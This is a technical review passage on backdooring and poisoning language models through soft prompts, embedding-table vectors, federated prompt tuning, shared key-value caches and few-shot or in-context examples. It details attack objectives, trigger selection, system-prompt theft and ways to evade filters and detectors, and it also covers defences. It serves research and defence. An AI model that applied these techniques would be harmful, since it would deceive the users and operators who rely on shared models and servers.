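The attacks described so far put a backdoor in the model's weights, directly or through the training data. Du and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead put the backdoor in a soft prompt, without changing the model. The victim may have a clean copy of BERT from Google and download only the soft prompt, a small file of vectors that adapts the model to a task. The model has the backdoor only while this file is loaded.

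In the hypothetical scenario for the attack called PPT (poisoned prompt tuning), a service provider trains a prompt for a common task and uploads it to a site like GitHub. Libraries such as OpenPrompt, from Tsinghua University, let users load prompts trained by others. A prompt of twenty vectors for the base version of BERT contains 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, or only about 60 kilobytes at four bytes each, while the model takes up 414 megabytes in the version that Wei and colleagues used.

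### Training the poisoned prompt

The attacker starts with a clean dataset for the task and picks examples that don't have the target label. They insert the trigger into these texts, change the labels to the target, and add the results to the clean data. In most of the experiments, the poisoned examples amounted to 10% of the clean set. The attacker then trains a soft prompt on the combined data while the model stays frozen. If θ stands for the numbers in the prompt, training looks for the θ that minimises

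E_clean[L(f(x; θ), y)] + E_poison[1{f(x + t; θ) ≠ y\*}].

Here f(x; θ) is the model's answer for text x with the prompt in front, y is the correct label, t is the trigger and y\* is the attacker's label. The first term is the ordinary task loss. In the second, 1{…} equals 1 if a triggered text gets any label other than y\* and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of triggered texts on which the backdoor fails. Because this share changes in jumps, gradient descent can't minimize it directly, so training presumably uses the ordinary loss for both clean and triggered texts, with y\* as the correct label for the triggered ones.

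Suppose the target label is negative. With the poisoned prompt, the model should still write "great" after "I would highly recommend this", but "terrible" once the trigger is in the review. The difference between the two words' scores is (E(great) − E(terrible)) · h, where h is the vector at the blank, so it must be positive without the trigger and negative with it. The model computes h from its whole input, including the prompt, the review and the trigger. With a clean prompt, a meaningless trigger word barely moves h. Training finds prompt vectors that change how the frozen layers react to that word, so that it pushes h strongly towards "terrible".

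Du and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The attack success rate, measured only on texts whose true label was not the target, was at least 99.2% in all 24 combinations of dataset and model. With clean prompts, the models gave the target label to at most 10.5% of such texts on the six tasks that classify a single text, and to between 10% and 44% on the two that compare a pair of sentences.

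In 22 of the 24 combinations, clean accuracy fell by no more than about one point, and in several it rose slightly. Both exceptions were T5 on sentence-pair tasks. Accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 81.4% on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and from 76.5% to 70.8% on RTE. Du and colleagues guess that T5's design makes it more fragile on these tasks, but they did not test this. A victim might not recognise such a drop without training a clean prompt for comparison, which would make the downloaded prompt unnecessary.

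The backdoor is evidently much easier to learn than some of the tasks. With the poisoned prompt for RTE, BERT classified only 54% of the clean pairs correctly, barely better than chance, yet the trigger worked every time.

In tests on spam filters, Kurita and colleagues' poisoned weights for full fine-tuning let at most 57.8% of spam through without ruining the filter, while PPT's trigger worked on every message in two spam datasets with all three models. The comparison is loose because Du and colleagues don't state whether their trigger made spam look legitimate or the reverse. Their attacker also has an easier job, since Kurita and colleagues' backdoor had to survive the victim's training, whereas a downloaded prompt is ready to use and the victim has no reason to train it further. If the victim did continue training it on clean data, every parameter that holds the backdoor could change.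 Gu and colleagues found that such training tends to weaken backdoors in added modules, but Du and colleagues did not test it on prompts.

The nearest fine-tuning equivalent of using somebody else's soft prompt would be downloading their finished classifier. A poisoned prompt does less damage than a poisoned classifier or pre-trained model, because it affects only the task it was made for and the victim can delete it. It may also attract less suspicion, since neither checking that the model is genuine nor scanning it with LMSanitator would reveal the backdoor.

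### How little room a backdoor needs

SST-2 has about 60,600 training sentences, and roughly 300 poisoned ones were enough for a strong backdoor. With about 180, the trigger worked 99.2% of the time on T5 and 86.4% on BERT, but only 21.3% on RoBERTa. With about 60, it hardly worked on any of them. Using a prompt of 50 vectors instead of 20 usually helped when there were few poisoned examples, and raised RoBERTa's 21.3% to 69.6%. However, the longer RoBERTa prompt did better with 120 poisoned examples (81.5%) than with 180, which shows that the results are noisy.

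An attacker who trains the prompt can use as much poisoned data as they like, so these thresholds hardly limit PPT. They matter more if the victim trains the prompt and the attacker can only add poisoned examples to the training data.

The soft prompt can also be very small. At the usual poisoning rate of 10%, a prompt of a single vector was enough for a 99% success rate. On T5, the trigger worked every time, whether it was at the start of the sentence, at the end or at a random place, and four other rare words worked as triggers at least 99% of the time.

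Du and colleagues also put several backdoors into one prompt. They used SST-5, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled with five grades from very negative to very positive, and gave each grade its own trigger. The five triggers had average success rates between 99.3% and 100%. The attacker can therefore choose which grade the model outputs, whereas in BToP the victim's choice of labels determines what each trigger does.

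With five backdoors, T5's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 42.0%, although the paper's text describes the backdoors as harmless to accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell by half a point and RoBERTa's by about two and a half. T5 lost no accuracy with four backdoors. The fifth may have exceeded what 20 vectors can hold alongside the task, or the training run may have gone badly.

### Prompts that meet unfamiliar data

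In the experiments so far, the attacker had the victim's dataset, which is plausible only if the victim works with public data. Du and colleagues therefore also trained prompts on one dataset and used them on another. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in that order.

| Prompt's training data and new data | Accuracy with the poisoned prompt | Accuracy with a clean prompt made for the new data | Attack success rate |
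|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to IMDB (film reviews) | 67.9 / 83.6 / 86.6 | 91.3 / 93.9 / 93.8 | 73.1 / 31.1 / 97.6 |
| Twitter to OffensEval (abusive posts) | 82.3 / 80.3 / 82.6 | 83.6 / 84.0 / 79.8 | 99.8 / 100 / 100 |
| Enron to Lingspam (spam) | 51.5 / 54.0 / 75.7 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.2 / 100 |
| QNLI to RTE (sentence pairs) | 51.6 / 54.2 / 53.1 | 54.5 / 62.8 / 76.5 | 95.2 / 89.7 / 100 |

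The attacker does best with abusive posts. The borrowed prompt was nearly as accurate as one made for the task, or slightly more accurate on T5, and its trigger almost never failed. A website operator who wanted a ready-made filter for abusive comments might well keep it. The spam prompt, however, was right only about half the time on BERT and RoBERTa, against 99.8% for a prompt made for the new messages, so anyone who tried it on a handful of emails would see that it was useless.

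The results for IMDB film reviews fall in between. The RoBERTa prompt was accurate enough that someone might use it, but its trigger worked on only 31.1% of reviews. Perhaps a single trigger word has less influence on a long IMDB review than on one sentence from SST-2, although switching from SST-2 to IMDB hardly affected T5's backdoor.

The researchers also tested the sentiment prompts on spam and abusive posts. Accuracy ranged from 18% to 70%, while the attack success rate stayed between 83% and 100%. They conclude that the trigger works whatever the task, because the prompt ties it directly to a label word. That may be right, but they give no success rates for clean prompts in these tests. A prompt that puts nearly every message in one class will appear to have a working trigger if that class is the target, and accuracy as low as 18% on a two-label task suggests that something like this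 happened. Users would also abandon a prompt that performed this badly.

### Whether anyone would download a soft prompt

Wei and colleagues doubt that PPT is a realistic threat. They argue that prompt tuning is meant to let people with few resources use large models, and that such people can easily train a prompt themselves instead of downloading one. They add that PPT and BadPrompt, a similar attack, need the victim's data or something close to it, which an attacker won't have if the data is private.

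The transfer tests partly support the second point. A prompt trained on similar data worked well for abusive posts but badly for spam, so an attacker without the right dataset runs a considerable risk of producing a prompt that nobody wants.

Training a soft prompt takes labelled examples and enough memory to pass gradients through the whole frozen model. The memory requirement is easy to meet for BERT but harder for a model with many billions of parameters. A user with no labelled data can't train a prompt at all and can't measure how well a downloaded one works, which makes them an easy target.

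Neither side gives figures on how often people download soft prompts, but the market has moved away from them, which supports Wei and colleagues' position. If an attacker published a poisoned prompt file today, probably few people would download it.

### A learned vector inside the model's file

People download whole models from strangers, and an attacker can hide a soft prompt in one. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, train a vector and write it into the model's token embedding table, in the row for a rarely used token. Anyone who then types that token loads the attacker's soft prompt without knowing it.

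The attacker needs only the public model and a few questions. Let x be a question, e the vector to train, and y₁ … y_m the tokens of the answer that the attacker wants. With e placed after the question, training minimises

L(e) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

the usual loss for predicting the next token, and changes nothing except e. PPT's loss had a term for clean examples, because its prompt sits in front of every input and has to do the task as well. This loss needs no such term, since e appears only when the trigger does.

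The attacker can choose the trigger after training. Yang and colleagues copied the same vector to another existing token and to a newly created one, and the attack worked exactly as before. A new token can cover a whole phrase, but adding one also requires changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

Yang and colleagues' attack needs to change only the trigger word's row in the embedding matrix. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Meta's Llama, that row holds 4,096 of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. Kurita and colleagues also replaced the embeddings of trigger words, but they had to retrain the model's other weights too.

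In the simplest test, the trigger had to make the model answer any request with a fixed target sentence. The three targets tested were a false claim about the 2020 US election, a false claim about vaccines and a threat of violence. Ten training examples were enough. Vicuna-7B produced the exact target in response to 999 of 1,000 test requests. The outputs of Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 and Mistral were also nearly identical to the target. Across all four models, scores on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap that equals 1 for identical texts, ranged from 0.961 to 1.

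A fixed sentence is easy to notice, so Yang and colleagues also trained vectors that change an answer without replacing it. One made the models talk like pirates while still addressing the question. Another language model judged that it succeeded on 84 to 99 of 100 requests. A different vector inserted a false claim about the election into otherwise normal answers. The researchers checked those answers by hand and report that some were more convincing than others.

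The same method can steal a system prompt. When the trigger was sent as the user's message, the four models each repeated exactly 96 to 100 of 100 system prompts, which were ordinary instructions from a training dataset. On a public collection of longer prompts that people actually use, Vicuna-7B's overlap score was 0.683, and it rose to 0.816 when the attacker trained on 100 examples.

### Finding the changed row

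Ordinary tests can't reveal this backdoor, because a model reads the altered row only when its input contains the trigger. The poisoned models got exactly the same scores as the originals on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. A model like BERT might show a slight difference, because it also uses the table to score candidate words for its output.

The ONION filter removed 99% of the triggers when the attacker used an unusual token, but as few as 3% when the trigger was an everyday expression of thanks.

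Comparing the altered model file with the original would work better. Yang and colleagues describe the model's weights as unchanged, but the embedding table is stored with them, so the two files differ in one row of that table. The altered file would not match a checksum from the model's maker, and a row-by-row comparison would show which token the attacker picked. Yang and colleagues recommend verifying where a model comes from, but they did not test this kind of comparison.

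Many users have no simple reference to compare their copy with. Some download a stranger's copy to avoid waiting for permission to use the original. Others want a quantized version, which stores every number less precisely to save memory. All its rows differ slightly from the original's, but a replaced row should still differ much more than the rest. Fine-tuned versions are harder to check because training can legitimately change many rows.

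Such copies are popular. Yang and colleagues counted 1.4 million downloads of the official Llama 2 chat model in March 2024 and about 248,000 of a single quantized version that a user had uploaded. An attacker could reach many people through such a copy, but these figures are not evidence that anyone has tried.

Fine-tuning a tampered copy may give users some protection. It would barely change the embedding row of a rare trigger, but it would change the layers that respond to it. The vectors for fixed sentences and altered answers transferred poorly between Vicuna-7B and Llama, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from, which suggests that these vectors depend on the exact weights.

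An unusual row isn't proof of an attack either, because added tokens can have legitimate uses. Yang and colleagues propose a "copyright token" that writers could place around a text to stop the model from using it in answers. In a small test, Mistral ignored the marked passage in all 20 cases and Llama 2 in 15. Model makers could also plant a secret token to recognise stolen copies. Adding learned vectors to the vocabulary is also one way to run soft prompts on standard software.

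### Prompts that many parties train together

In federated prompt tuning, users both train a prompt and download one, whereas Wei and colleagues assume in their objection that users do only one or the other. Several organisations, such as hospitals that can't share patient records, each train a soft prompt on their own data and send it to a central server. The server combines the prompts, usually by averaging, and returns the result for another round of training. Every participant therefore uses a prompt that the others helped to train.

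*FedPrompt* (2022) applies PPT to this arrangement. The attacker controls one or more participants and changes only their training data, by adding triggered examples with the target label. Averaging weakens the attack. If 20 participants contribute equally and one prompt differs from the rest by a vector d, the average moves by only d/20. The attacker could exaggerate the difference twentyfold, but the server might easily notice such an outlier. *SABRE-FL* (2025) likewise describes the backdoor's signal as weaker and more sensitive to noise when it passes through the combined prompt. *BadPromptFL* (2025) stresses that the server's averaging also spreads a malicious prompt to all the other participants.

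*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around the dilution by putting most of the attack in the trigger. The paper uses CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of text descriptions. Before the joint training begins, the attacker designs an image pattern that moves any picture's vector towards the target class in the frozen model. In each round, the attacker adjusts the pattern to the current shared prompt, trains a local prompt with a two-part loss like PPT's (one part for clean images and one for triggered images), and sends only the prompt to the server.

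With one attacker among 20 participants, this raised the attack success rate from 19.8% to 90.4% on images from other classes, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed. The attacker's prompts also stayed close to the honest ones. Honest prompts already varied considerably because each participant had images of different things, so a server that looks for outliers has little evidence for identifying the attacker.

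ShadowFPT is in some ways closer to AToP than to a backdoor stored in a prompt, since its attacker has to know the frozen model and search for an input that misleads it. The result also may not hold for text, because a text trigger has to consist of actual tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts until it works, as they can with the pixels of an image.

### Servers that accept vectors from users

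Soft prompts have also exposed systems to an ordinary software flaw that involves no backdoor. The serving engine vLLM can accept prompt vectors in a user's request. Versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 loaded these vectors without sufficient checks, according to *CVE-2025-62164*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

The problem concerned sparse tensors, which save space by listing only the non-zero numbers and their positions. To use one, the server expands it into a full array and writes each number at its listed position. If a malicious file lists a position outside the array, the server overwrites some other part of its memory. PyTorch, the library that does the expansion, can check for such positions, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default. An attacker could crash the server this way and possibly run their own code on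 it.

OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists a low level of access as a requirement. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the attack as open to users who have not logged in. The difference may depend on how an operator sets up the server. In *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, Underhill (2025) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who warned that anyone with access to the interface could potentially exploit the flaw.

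The first fix only disabled the feature by default. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a January advisory, states that attackers could still crash a server if its operator had re-enabled the feature. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), a June follow-up, lists every version from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0 as affected.

This reverses the roles in PPT, because the server's operator is the victim and the user supplies the file. The numbers in the file don't need to form a meaningful prompt. Validating the input solves the problem completely, which isn't true of a learned backdoor. The flaw is still an argument against some researchers' recommendation to offer vector prompts to the public, because the software has to handle more complicated input than text. Switching the feature off by default also makes soft prompts a little harder to use.

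### Stored caches as hidden prompts

Many servers reuse vectors computed from other people's requests, without anyone deciding to download them. When a language model processes text, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which the model uses to process later tokens. Servers save these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. P-tuning v2 trains vectors of the same form, so a saved cache can act much like a soft prompt.

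The usual kind of reuse is safe in this respect because the server reuses a passage's cache only if everything before the passage is also the same, so it would have computed the same vectors anyway. Some newer systems save more time by reusing a passage's cache wherever that passage appears. But the cached keys and values also depend on the text that originally preceded the passage, and they contain traces of it.

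*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. The attacker takes a document that many users are likely to include, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions, and sends it to the server with an optimised text in front. The server saves the document's cache, which the attacker's text has altered. When another user's request includes the same document, the server loads the altered cache, and the answer follows the attacker's aim even though the request contains none of the attacker's words.

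A single attempt at the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues report that it remained effective when the server recomputed up to half of the saved vectors, and when more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text came in between. The attacker optimises the text on a copy of the model or, less reliably, on a different one. The attack only works if the server reuses passages regardless of what precedes them and shares its cache between users, so an operator can block it by disabling either feature. Compressing the cache did not prevent the attack.

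A second attack needs no copy of the model. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) studied a system that saves the caches of earlier answers to help with similar questions later. The attacker uses ordinary chat to lead the model into misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking answer. The system discards the reasoning and saves the answer's cache, which the reasoning has already influenced.

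On three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong result up to 79% of the time when a later user asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for. For other questions on the same topic, the rate was between 16% and 46%. A detector for malicious prompts flagged only 1% of the saved answers. But those answers contain the attacker's wrong conclusion in plain text, so some of the effect may come from words that a fact check could catch.

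An attacker who can write to the server's memory can steer the model more directly by changing the cache. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced part of the cache with cached content from a different topic while Qwen 3 models were writing. This steered the text without changing the visible prompt. Someone with that much access could do much other damage, so the two attacks that work through normal requests are more concerning.

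## Poisoning the few examples used for prompt learning

Du and colleagues had about 60,000 labelled sentences for training a poisoned soft prompt, but many people use prompts because they have only a few dozen. In a training set of 32 examples, two poisoned ones make up 6.25% of the data and ten make up 31%, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour with very few poisoned examples. But each one also affects how the model treats ordinary inputs, and the backdoor is useless if the classifier performs too poorly on them for anyone to keep using it.

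### How poison unbalances a small dataset

Suppose an attacker uses Du and colleagues' method on a sentiment classifier, adding negative reviews that contain the trigger and have the label "positive". Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *TrojFSP*, worked out what this does when each class has only 16 examples. If the attacker poisons a share α of the examples in every other class, the target class ends up with

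m + αm(n − 1)

examples, where m is the number per class and n is the number of classes. With two classes and α = 0.5, that is 24 positive examples against 16 negative ones. With five classes, it is 48 against 16 for each of the others. The model then learns to favour the target label even when the trigger is absent. On SST-2, this simple attack on a soft prompt succeeded 94.1% of the time but cut clean accuracy from 78.1% to 56.5%, not much better than guessing. Using less poison didn't help, because at α = 0.1 the attack succeeded only 35.4% of the time.

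Poisoned examples also unbalance a large dataset, but with thousands of clean examples the model still learns to tell the labels apart, which may be why PPT usually reduced accuracy so little.

Small datasets do help the attacker in one way, because users can't measure accuracy well with so few examples. If a user tests on 32 examples and measures 78% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 32), or about 7 percentage points. The user would probably notice a drop to 56.5%, but could easily mistake a drop of five or ten points for chance. Researchers measure clean accuracy on test sets of hundreds or thousands of examples, so they can detect damage that such a user would miss.

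### Triggers that already suggest the target label

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tried to preserve accuracy by choosing better triggers. The attacker is a service provider who receives a few examples from a user, along with a request for a trained model, and returns a model with a backdoor. The user never sees the poisoned examples, so wrong labels don't reveal the attack.

A model has to learn the link between a meaningless trigger and the target label from scratch, which takes more examples than the attacker has. BadPrompt therefore uses words that already suggest the label. The provider trains a clean model on the user's data and draws random combinations of words from sentences with the target label. It then tests each combination by itself on the clean model and keeps the 20 or so that the model most confidently assigns to the target label. If that label is positive, these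 are fragments of favourable reviews.

Some of the scraps also resemble sentences from other classes, and training the model to give them the target label would lower its accuracy. Let h(τ) be the clean model's internal vector for candidate trigger τ, and let h̄ be the average vector of the training sentences from the other classes. The attacker computes

cos(h(τ), h̄),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and keeps the candidates with the lowest values. Without this step, clean accuracy on TREC's question types fell from 85.5% to 68.1%.

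Finally, the method tries to pick the best trigger for each sentence. If eᵢ is the embedding of trigger i, s is the embedding of the sentence and [eᵢ; s] is the two joined end to end, the probability of choosing trigger i is

αᵢ = exp([eᵢ; s] · u) / Σₖ exp([eₖ; s] · u),

where u is a vector that the attacker trains. Drawing one trigger at random with these probabilities would stop the training of u, because gradients can't pass through a discrete choice. A technique called Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a blend. Trigger i gets the weight

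βᵢ = exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ) / t) / Σₖ exp((log αₖ + Gₖ) / t),

and the model receives the weighted average of all the trigger embeddings. The random numbers Gᵢ let different triggers win on different draws, and a low temperature t gives the winner nearly all the weight. Leaving the random numbers aside, triggers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at t = 1 but get about 0.98 and 0.02 at t = 0.1.

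Taken literally, the formula for αᵢ can't match triggers to sentences. The part of u that multiplies s adds the same amount to every trigger's score, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the trigger probabilities are the same for every sentence. The method as written can only learn which triggers work best overall. This still seems to help, since on MR, a set of film-review sentences, the learned choice succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% for always using the top candidate.

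### Two poisoned examples out of 32

The experiments used RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class. Cai and colleagues attacked P-tuning v1 and DART, a soft-prompt method without P-tuning v1's extra network. With DART and only two poisoned examples, they report attack success rates above 97% on MR, CR (product reviews) and SUBJ (classifying sentences as subjective or objective). In a later table, they report 94.6% for CR without stating how many examples were poisoned. In the same table, the backdoored models' accuracy on clean inputs was between 85.5% and 92.0% on the five tasks.

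Two older attacks, EP and LWS, had even higher success rates, but their clean accuracy was around 50% on the two-label tasks and 20% on TREC, which has six labels. A classifier that gives every input the attacker's label would get similar figures. Kurita and colleagues' method kept its accuracy with little poison but lost much of it as the poison increased.

The success rates reported for BadPrompt are hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues define success as the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies once the trigger is added, and they add triggers to the whole test set. On a test set split evenly between two labels, this would limit the rate to about 50%, because half the inputs already have the target label and assigning it to them isn't an error. They must have counted differently, but they don't explain how. Their main results also don't include a success rate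 for a clean model. The clean model already assigns these triggers to the target label, so adding a few words of praise to a short negative review might change the answer without any backdoor.

Although the paper presents BadPrompt as an attack on soft prompts, the attack's training also updates RoBERTa's weights, so it is closer to prompt-based fine-tuning than to prompt tuning. The provider has to deliver a modified model of about 355 million parameters, and starting from a genuine copy of RoBERTa doesn't make that model safe. A user who accepted only the soft prompt and loaded it into an official copy of RoBERTa would avoid whatever part of the backdoor was in the weights.

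### A backdoor in one vector of a frozen model's prompt

Zheng and colleagues ran BadPrompt on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large frozen. The attack succeeded 86.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 68.0%, ten points below that of a clean prompt. PPT did slightly better, with 90.1% attack success and 70.5% clean accuracy. They were testing both attacks as rivals to their own, TrojFSP, and give little detail on how they adapted the two. But the drop in accuracy is plausible, since a few soft-prompt vectors have to learn both the task and the backdoor from 32 sentences.

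TrojFSP leaves the weights alone and corrects the imbalance between classes. It multiplies the loss on the target class's clean examples by a weight β, chosen so that

β + α(n − 1) = 1.

With two classes and α = β = 0.5, the target class counts as eight clean and eight poisoned examples, matching the 16 in the other class.

The attack also limits how much of the prompt it changes. Twenty vectors for RoBERTa-large contain 20,480 numbers, enough to memorise a few dozen sentences without learning anything that applies to new ones. TrojFSP puts the backdoor in a single vector, the one that matters least to the model's accuracy. An extra loss term trains this vector to receive high attention when the trigger is present and little when it's absent. The table gives the results on SST-2, in percent, as Zheng and colleagues added these changes one after another.

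| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.1 | – |
| Simple poisoning | 56.5 | 94.1 |
| Balanced classes | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| Balanced classes, one poisoned vector | 75.1 | 93.5 |
| Balanced classes, one poisoned vector, attention term | 77.5 | 99.3 |

The full attack, triggered by a grammatical pattern, succeeded 97.3% to 99.9% of the time on five datasets with RoBERTa-large, T5-base and GPT-J. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. Zheng and colleagues don't state whether they counted inputs that already had the target label, or how often a clean prompt gave that label to inputs with the pattern, so some of the success may not come from the backdoor.

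Scarce data made the attack harder. The success rate was 79.8% with 8 examples per class instead of 16, and 99.9% with 128. With 128 examples per class, the backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Zheng and colleagues tried to defend against the attack by deleting the prompt vectors that seemed least important. This can miss a backdoor placed in the least important vector, because the ranking depends on the inputs used to measure importance. The attack still succeeded 40.9% of the time on RoBERTa-large and 53.1% on T5, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points on both. As with PPT, users can avoid the attack by training the prompt themselves.

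### Poison with correct labels

Users who train their own prompts are still vulnerable if the attacker supplies the examples. But a user can read 32 examples in a few minutes and would probably notice a negative review labelled positive. Clean-label poisoning avoids this kind of detection by keeping every label correct.

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents a clean-label attack called ProAttack, in which the trigger is the wording of the prompt. The attacker writes a normal prompt and a trigger prompt that ask for the same thing in different words, then adds the trigger prompt to some examples of the target class and the normal prompt to all other examples.

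Suppose the target label is positive and 8 of the 16 positive reviews get the special wording. All 8 reviews with that wording are then labeled positive, compared with 8 of the 24 reviews with the normal wording. The model can reduce its training loss by treating the special wording as a sign of a positive review, and the training data contains no negative reviews with that wording to correct the mistake. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts the special wording around a negative review.

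This requires the examples with normal wording, because if all 32 reviews had the special wording, it would not help the model predict the label. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such contrast can make a backdoor much stronger. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", and on correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When they then put the patch on those other digits, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them "7". This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. Without these clean pictures, the classifier could predict the wrong label from the shapes of the digits, but with them it had to use the patch.

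These experiments used far more data than a few-shot classifier has, so they support the explanation of ProAttack but not its success rates. In another of Clarke and colleagues' tests, a language model trained on the poisoned examples alone showed no sign of the backdoor, which appeared only after they mixed in clean examples. Checking contributed data by training a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore miss a backdoor.

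### How well ProAttack works

On full datasets, ProAttack succeeded at least 99% of the time with BERT-base and BERT-large on SST-2, AG News and OLID (a set of offensive and harmless posts). Clean accuracy was never more than 0.3 points below that of an unpoisoned model with a prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on five tasks, using 16 examples per class (24 for OLID). The attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the special wording that the model misclassified, was above 90% in 19 of the 20 combinations and 83.5% in the other. Clean accuracy was lower than that of clean models that use a prompt in 14 of the 20 cases, by as much as 13.6 points for RoBERTa-large on SST-2. The improvement in clean accuracy that they report is relative to models that use no prompt. The imbalance in wording may be one reason for the drop. In the example with eight poisoned reviews, two thirds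 of the reviews with normal wording are negative, which could bias the model toward labeling ordinary reviews negative.

ProAttack also needs more poisoned examples than BadPrompt. With BERT-large on SST-2, its success rate was 12.8% with two poisoned examples, 41.1% with four and 96.5% with eight. Clean accuracy fell from 88.3% with two to 81.1% with eight. For GPT-Neo on MR with six poisoned examples, the paper's text lists a success rate of over 95%, but its table lists 63.8%.

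Someone who inspects the labels would find nothing wrong, because each review matches its label and each prompt is a sensible question. The pattern is visible only in a count of how often each wording occurs with each label. Replacing every prompt with the same template should destroy the association, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

For the same reason, ProAttack probably can't work against a user who writes one template and applies it to everything. The attacker has to train the model or supply examples with the prompts already included. The attacker also needs to control the prompt's wording at run time, which an application that always adds its own template would not normally allow. Datasets that deliberately mix many phrasings of the same instruction are more exposed.

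Filters for odd words don't work well against a natural prompt. In the tests on full datasets, ONION, one such filter, left the attack's success rate between 54.8% and 99.6%. A second defence, which rewrites every input in a fixed grammatical form, reduced the success rate to between 21.2% and 41.2% on SST-2 and AG News but had almost no effect on OLID. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 10 to 16 points.

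### Detecting triggers by masking words

Most defences against backdoors need more clean data than a few-shot user has. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi et al., 2023) introduces masking-differential prompting, which is designed to work with 16 examples per class. The method relies on the trigger having more influence on the model's output than the rest of the text. Hiding the trigger therefore changes the output a lot, while hiding a few words of an ordinary review changes it only slightly.

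The defender first runs the few clean examples through the model and stores the full set of word probabilities at the blank for each one as a reference point, or anchor. For each new input, the defender computes how far its word probabilities are from each anchor, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. With 32 anchors, this gives 32 distances. The defender then runs 50 trials, each time hiding a random fifth of the input's words, recomputing the distances and checking how far the ranking of the anchors has changed. A one-word trigger is hidden in about 10 of the 50 trials, and in those the input looks like a different class. If the changes in ranking vary too much from trial to trial, the system rejects the input.

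An attacker could try to evade this by weakening the trigger. For a simplified case with two labels, one anchor and one hidden word at a time, Xi and colleagues prove that an attack escapes detection only if

|h(κ⁺) − h(κ⁻)| ≤ γn / √(n − 1).

Here n is the number of words, γ is the detection threshold, κ⁺ is the lowest probability of the target label while the trigger is visible, κ⁻ is the highest probability of that label once the trigger is hidden, and h measures the distance from the anchor. To stay under the limit, the attacker must bring κ⁺ closer to κ⁻, which makes the trigger less reliable.

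The tests used RoBERTa-large with DART, five datasets and five attacks, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of clean training examples. The defence missed between 0% and 10.9% of triggered inputs. ONION missed 4.1% to 80.6%, and two other defences did worse. ONION did better than the new defence in three of the 25 cases in Xi and colleagues' table, although they write that their method missed the fewest in every case. A simpler version without the anchors, which only measured changes in the model's confidence, missed up to 83.1%.

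The defence works less well with prompts made of real words, where it missed up to 37.9% of triggered inputs. This is probably because the defender can train a soft prompt to keep the output on clean inputs steady when words are masked, while a prompt made of real words is harder to adjust in this way. Rejecting 5% of clean inputs is also a lot for a busy service, and running 50 masked copies of each input takes a lot of computation.

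All five attacks planted the backdoor in the model's weights beforehand, and the user's few examples were clean. If an attacker had poisoned those examples, the anchors and the threshold would be unreliable too. Xi and colleagues leave BadPrompt to future work. The triggers they tested were all inserted words or sentences, and masking a few words would not remove a grammatical pattern like TrojFSP's. ProAttack's trigger is in the template, which the defence doesn't mask. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) uses a few examples to remove the backdoor from the model instead of filtering its inputs.

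### Poisoned examples inside a text prompt

A text prompt can include solved examples for the model to imitate, a technique called in-context learning. If an attacker poisons these examples, deleting them removes the poison, because no training takes place. But the attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights and can, for instance, insert the poisoned examples through a shared prompt template.

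*ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on SST-2, counting only triggered inputs whose true label was not the target. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on Meta's OPT-66B, 93.3% on LLaMA-2-7B and 47.6% on LLaMA-3-8B, but only 7.2% on GPT-4o, where ordinary mistakes may account for part of the figure. Newer models aren't always safer, as shown by another attack that adds a false step to worked solutions of maths problems. Both LLaMA models usually copied the false step, but LLaMA-3-8B gave the attacker's final answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% for LLaMA-2-7B, apparently because it was better at carrying the step through to the result.

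Poisoned examples can also do harm without a trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ICLPoison, an attack that makes small changes to the text of the examples. It lowered accuracy by up to 10% on models including GPT-4.

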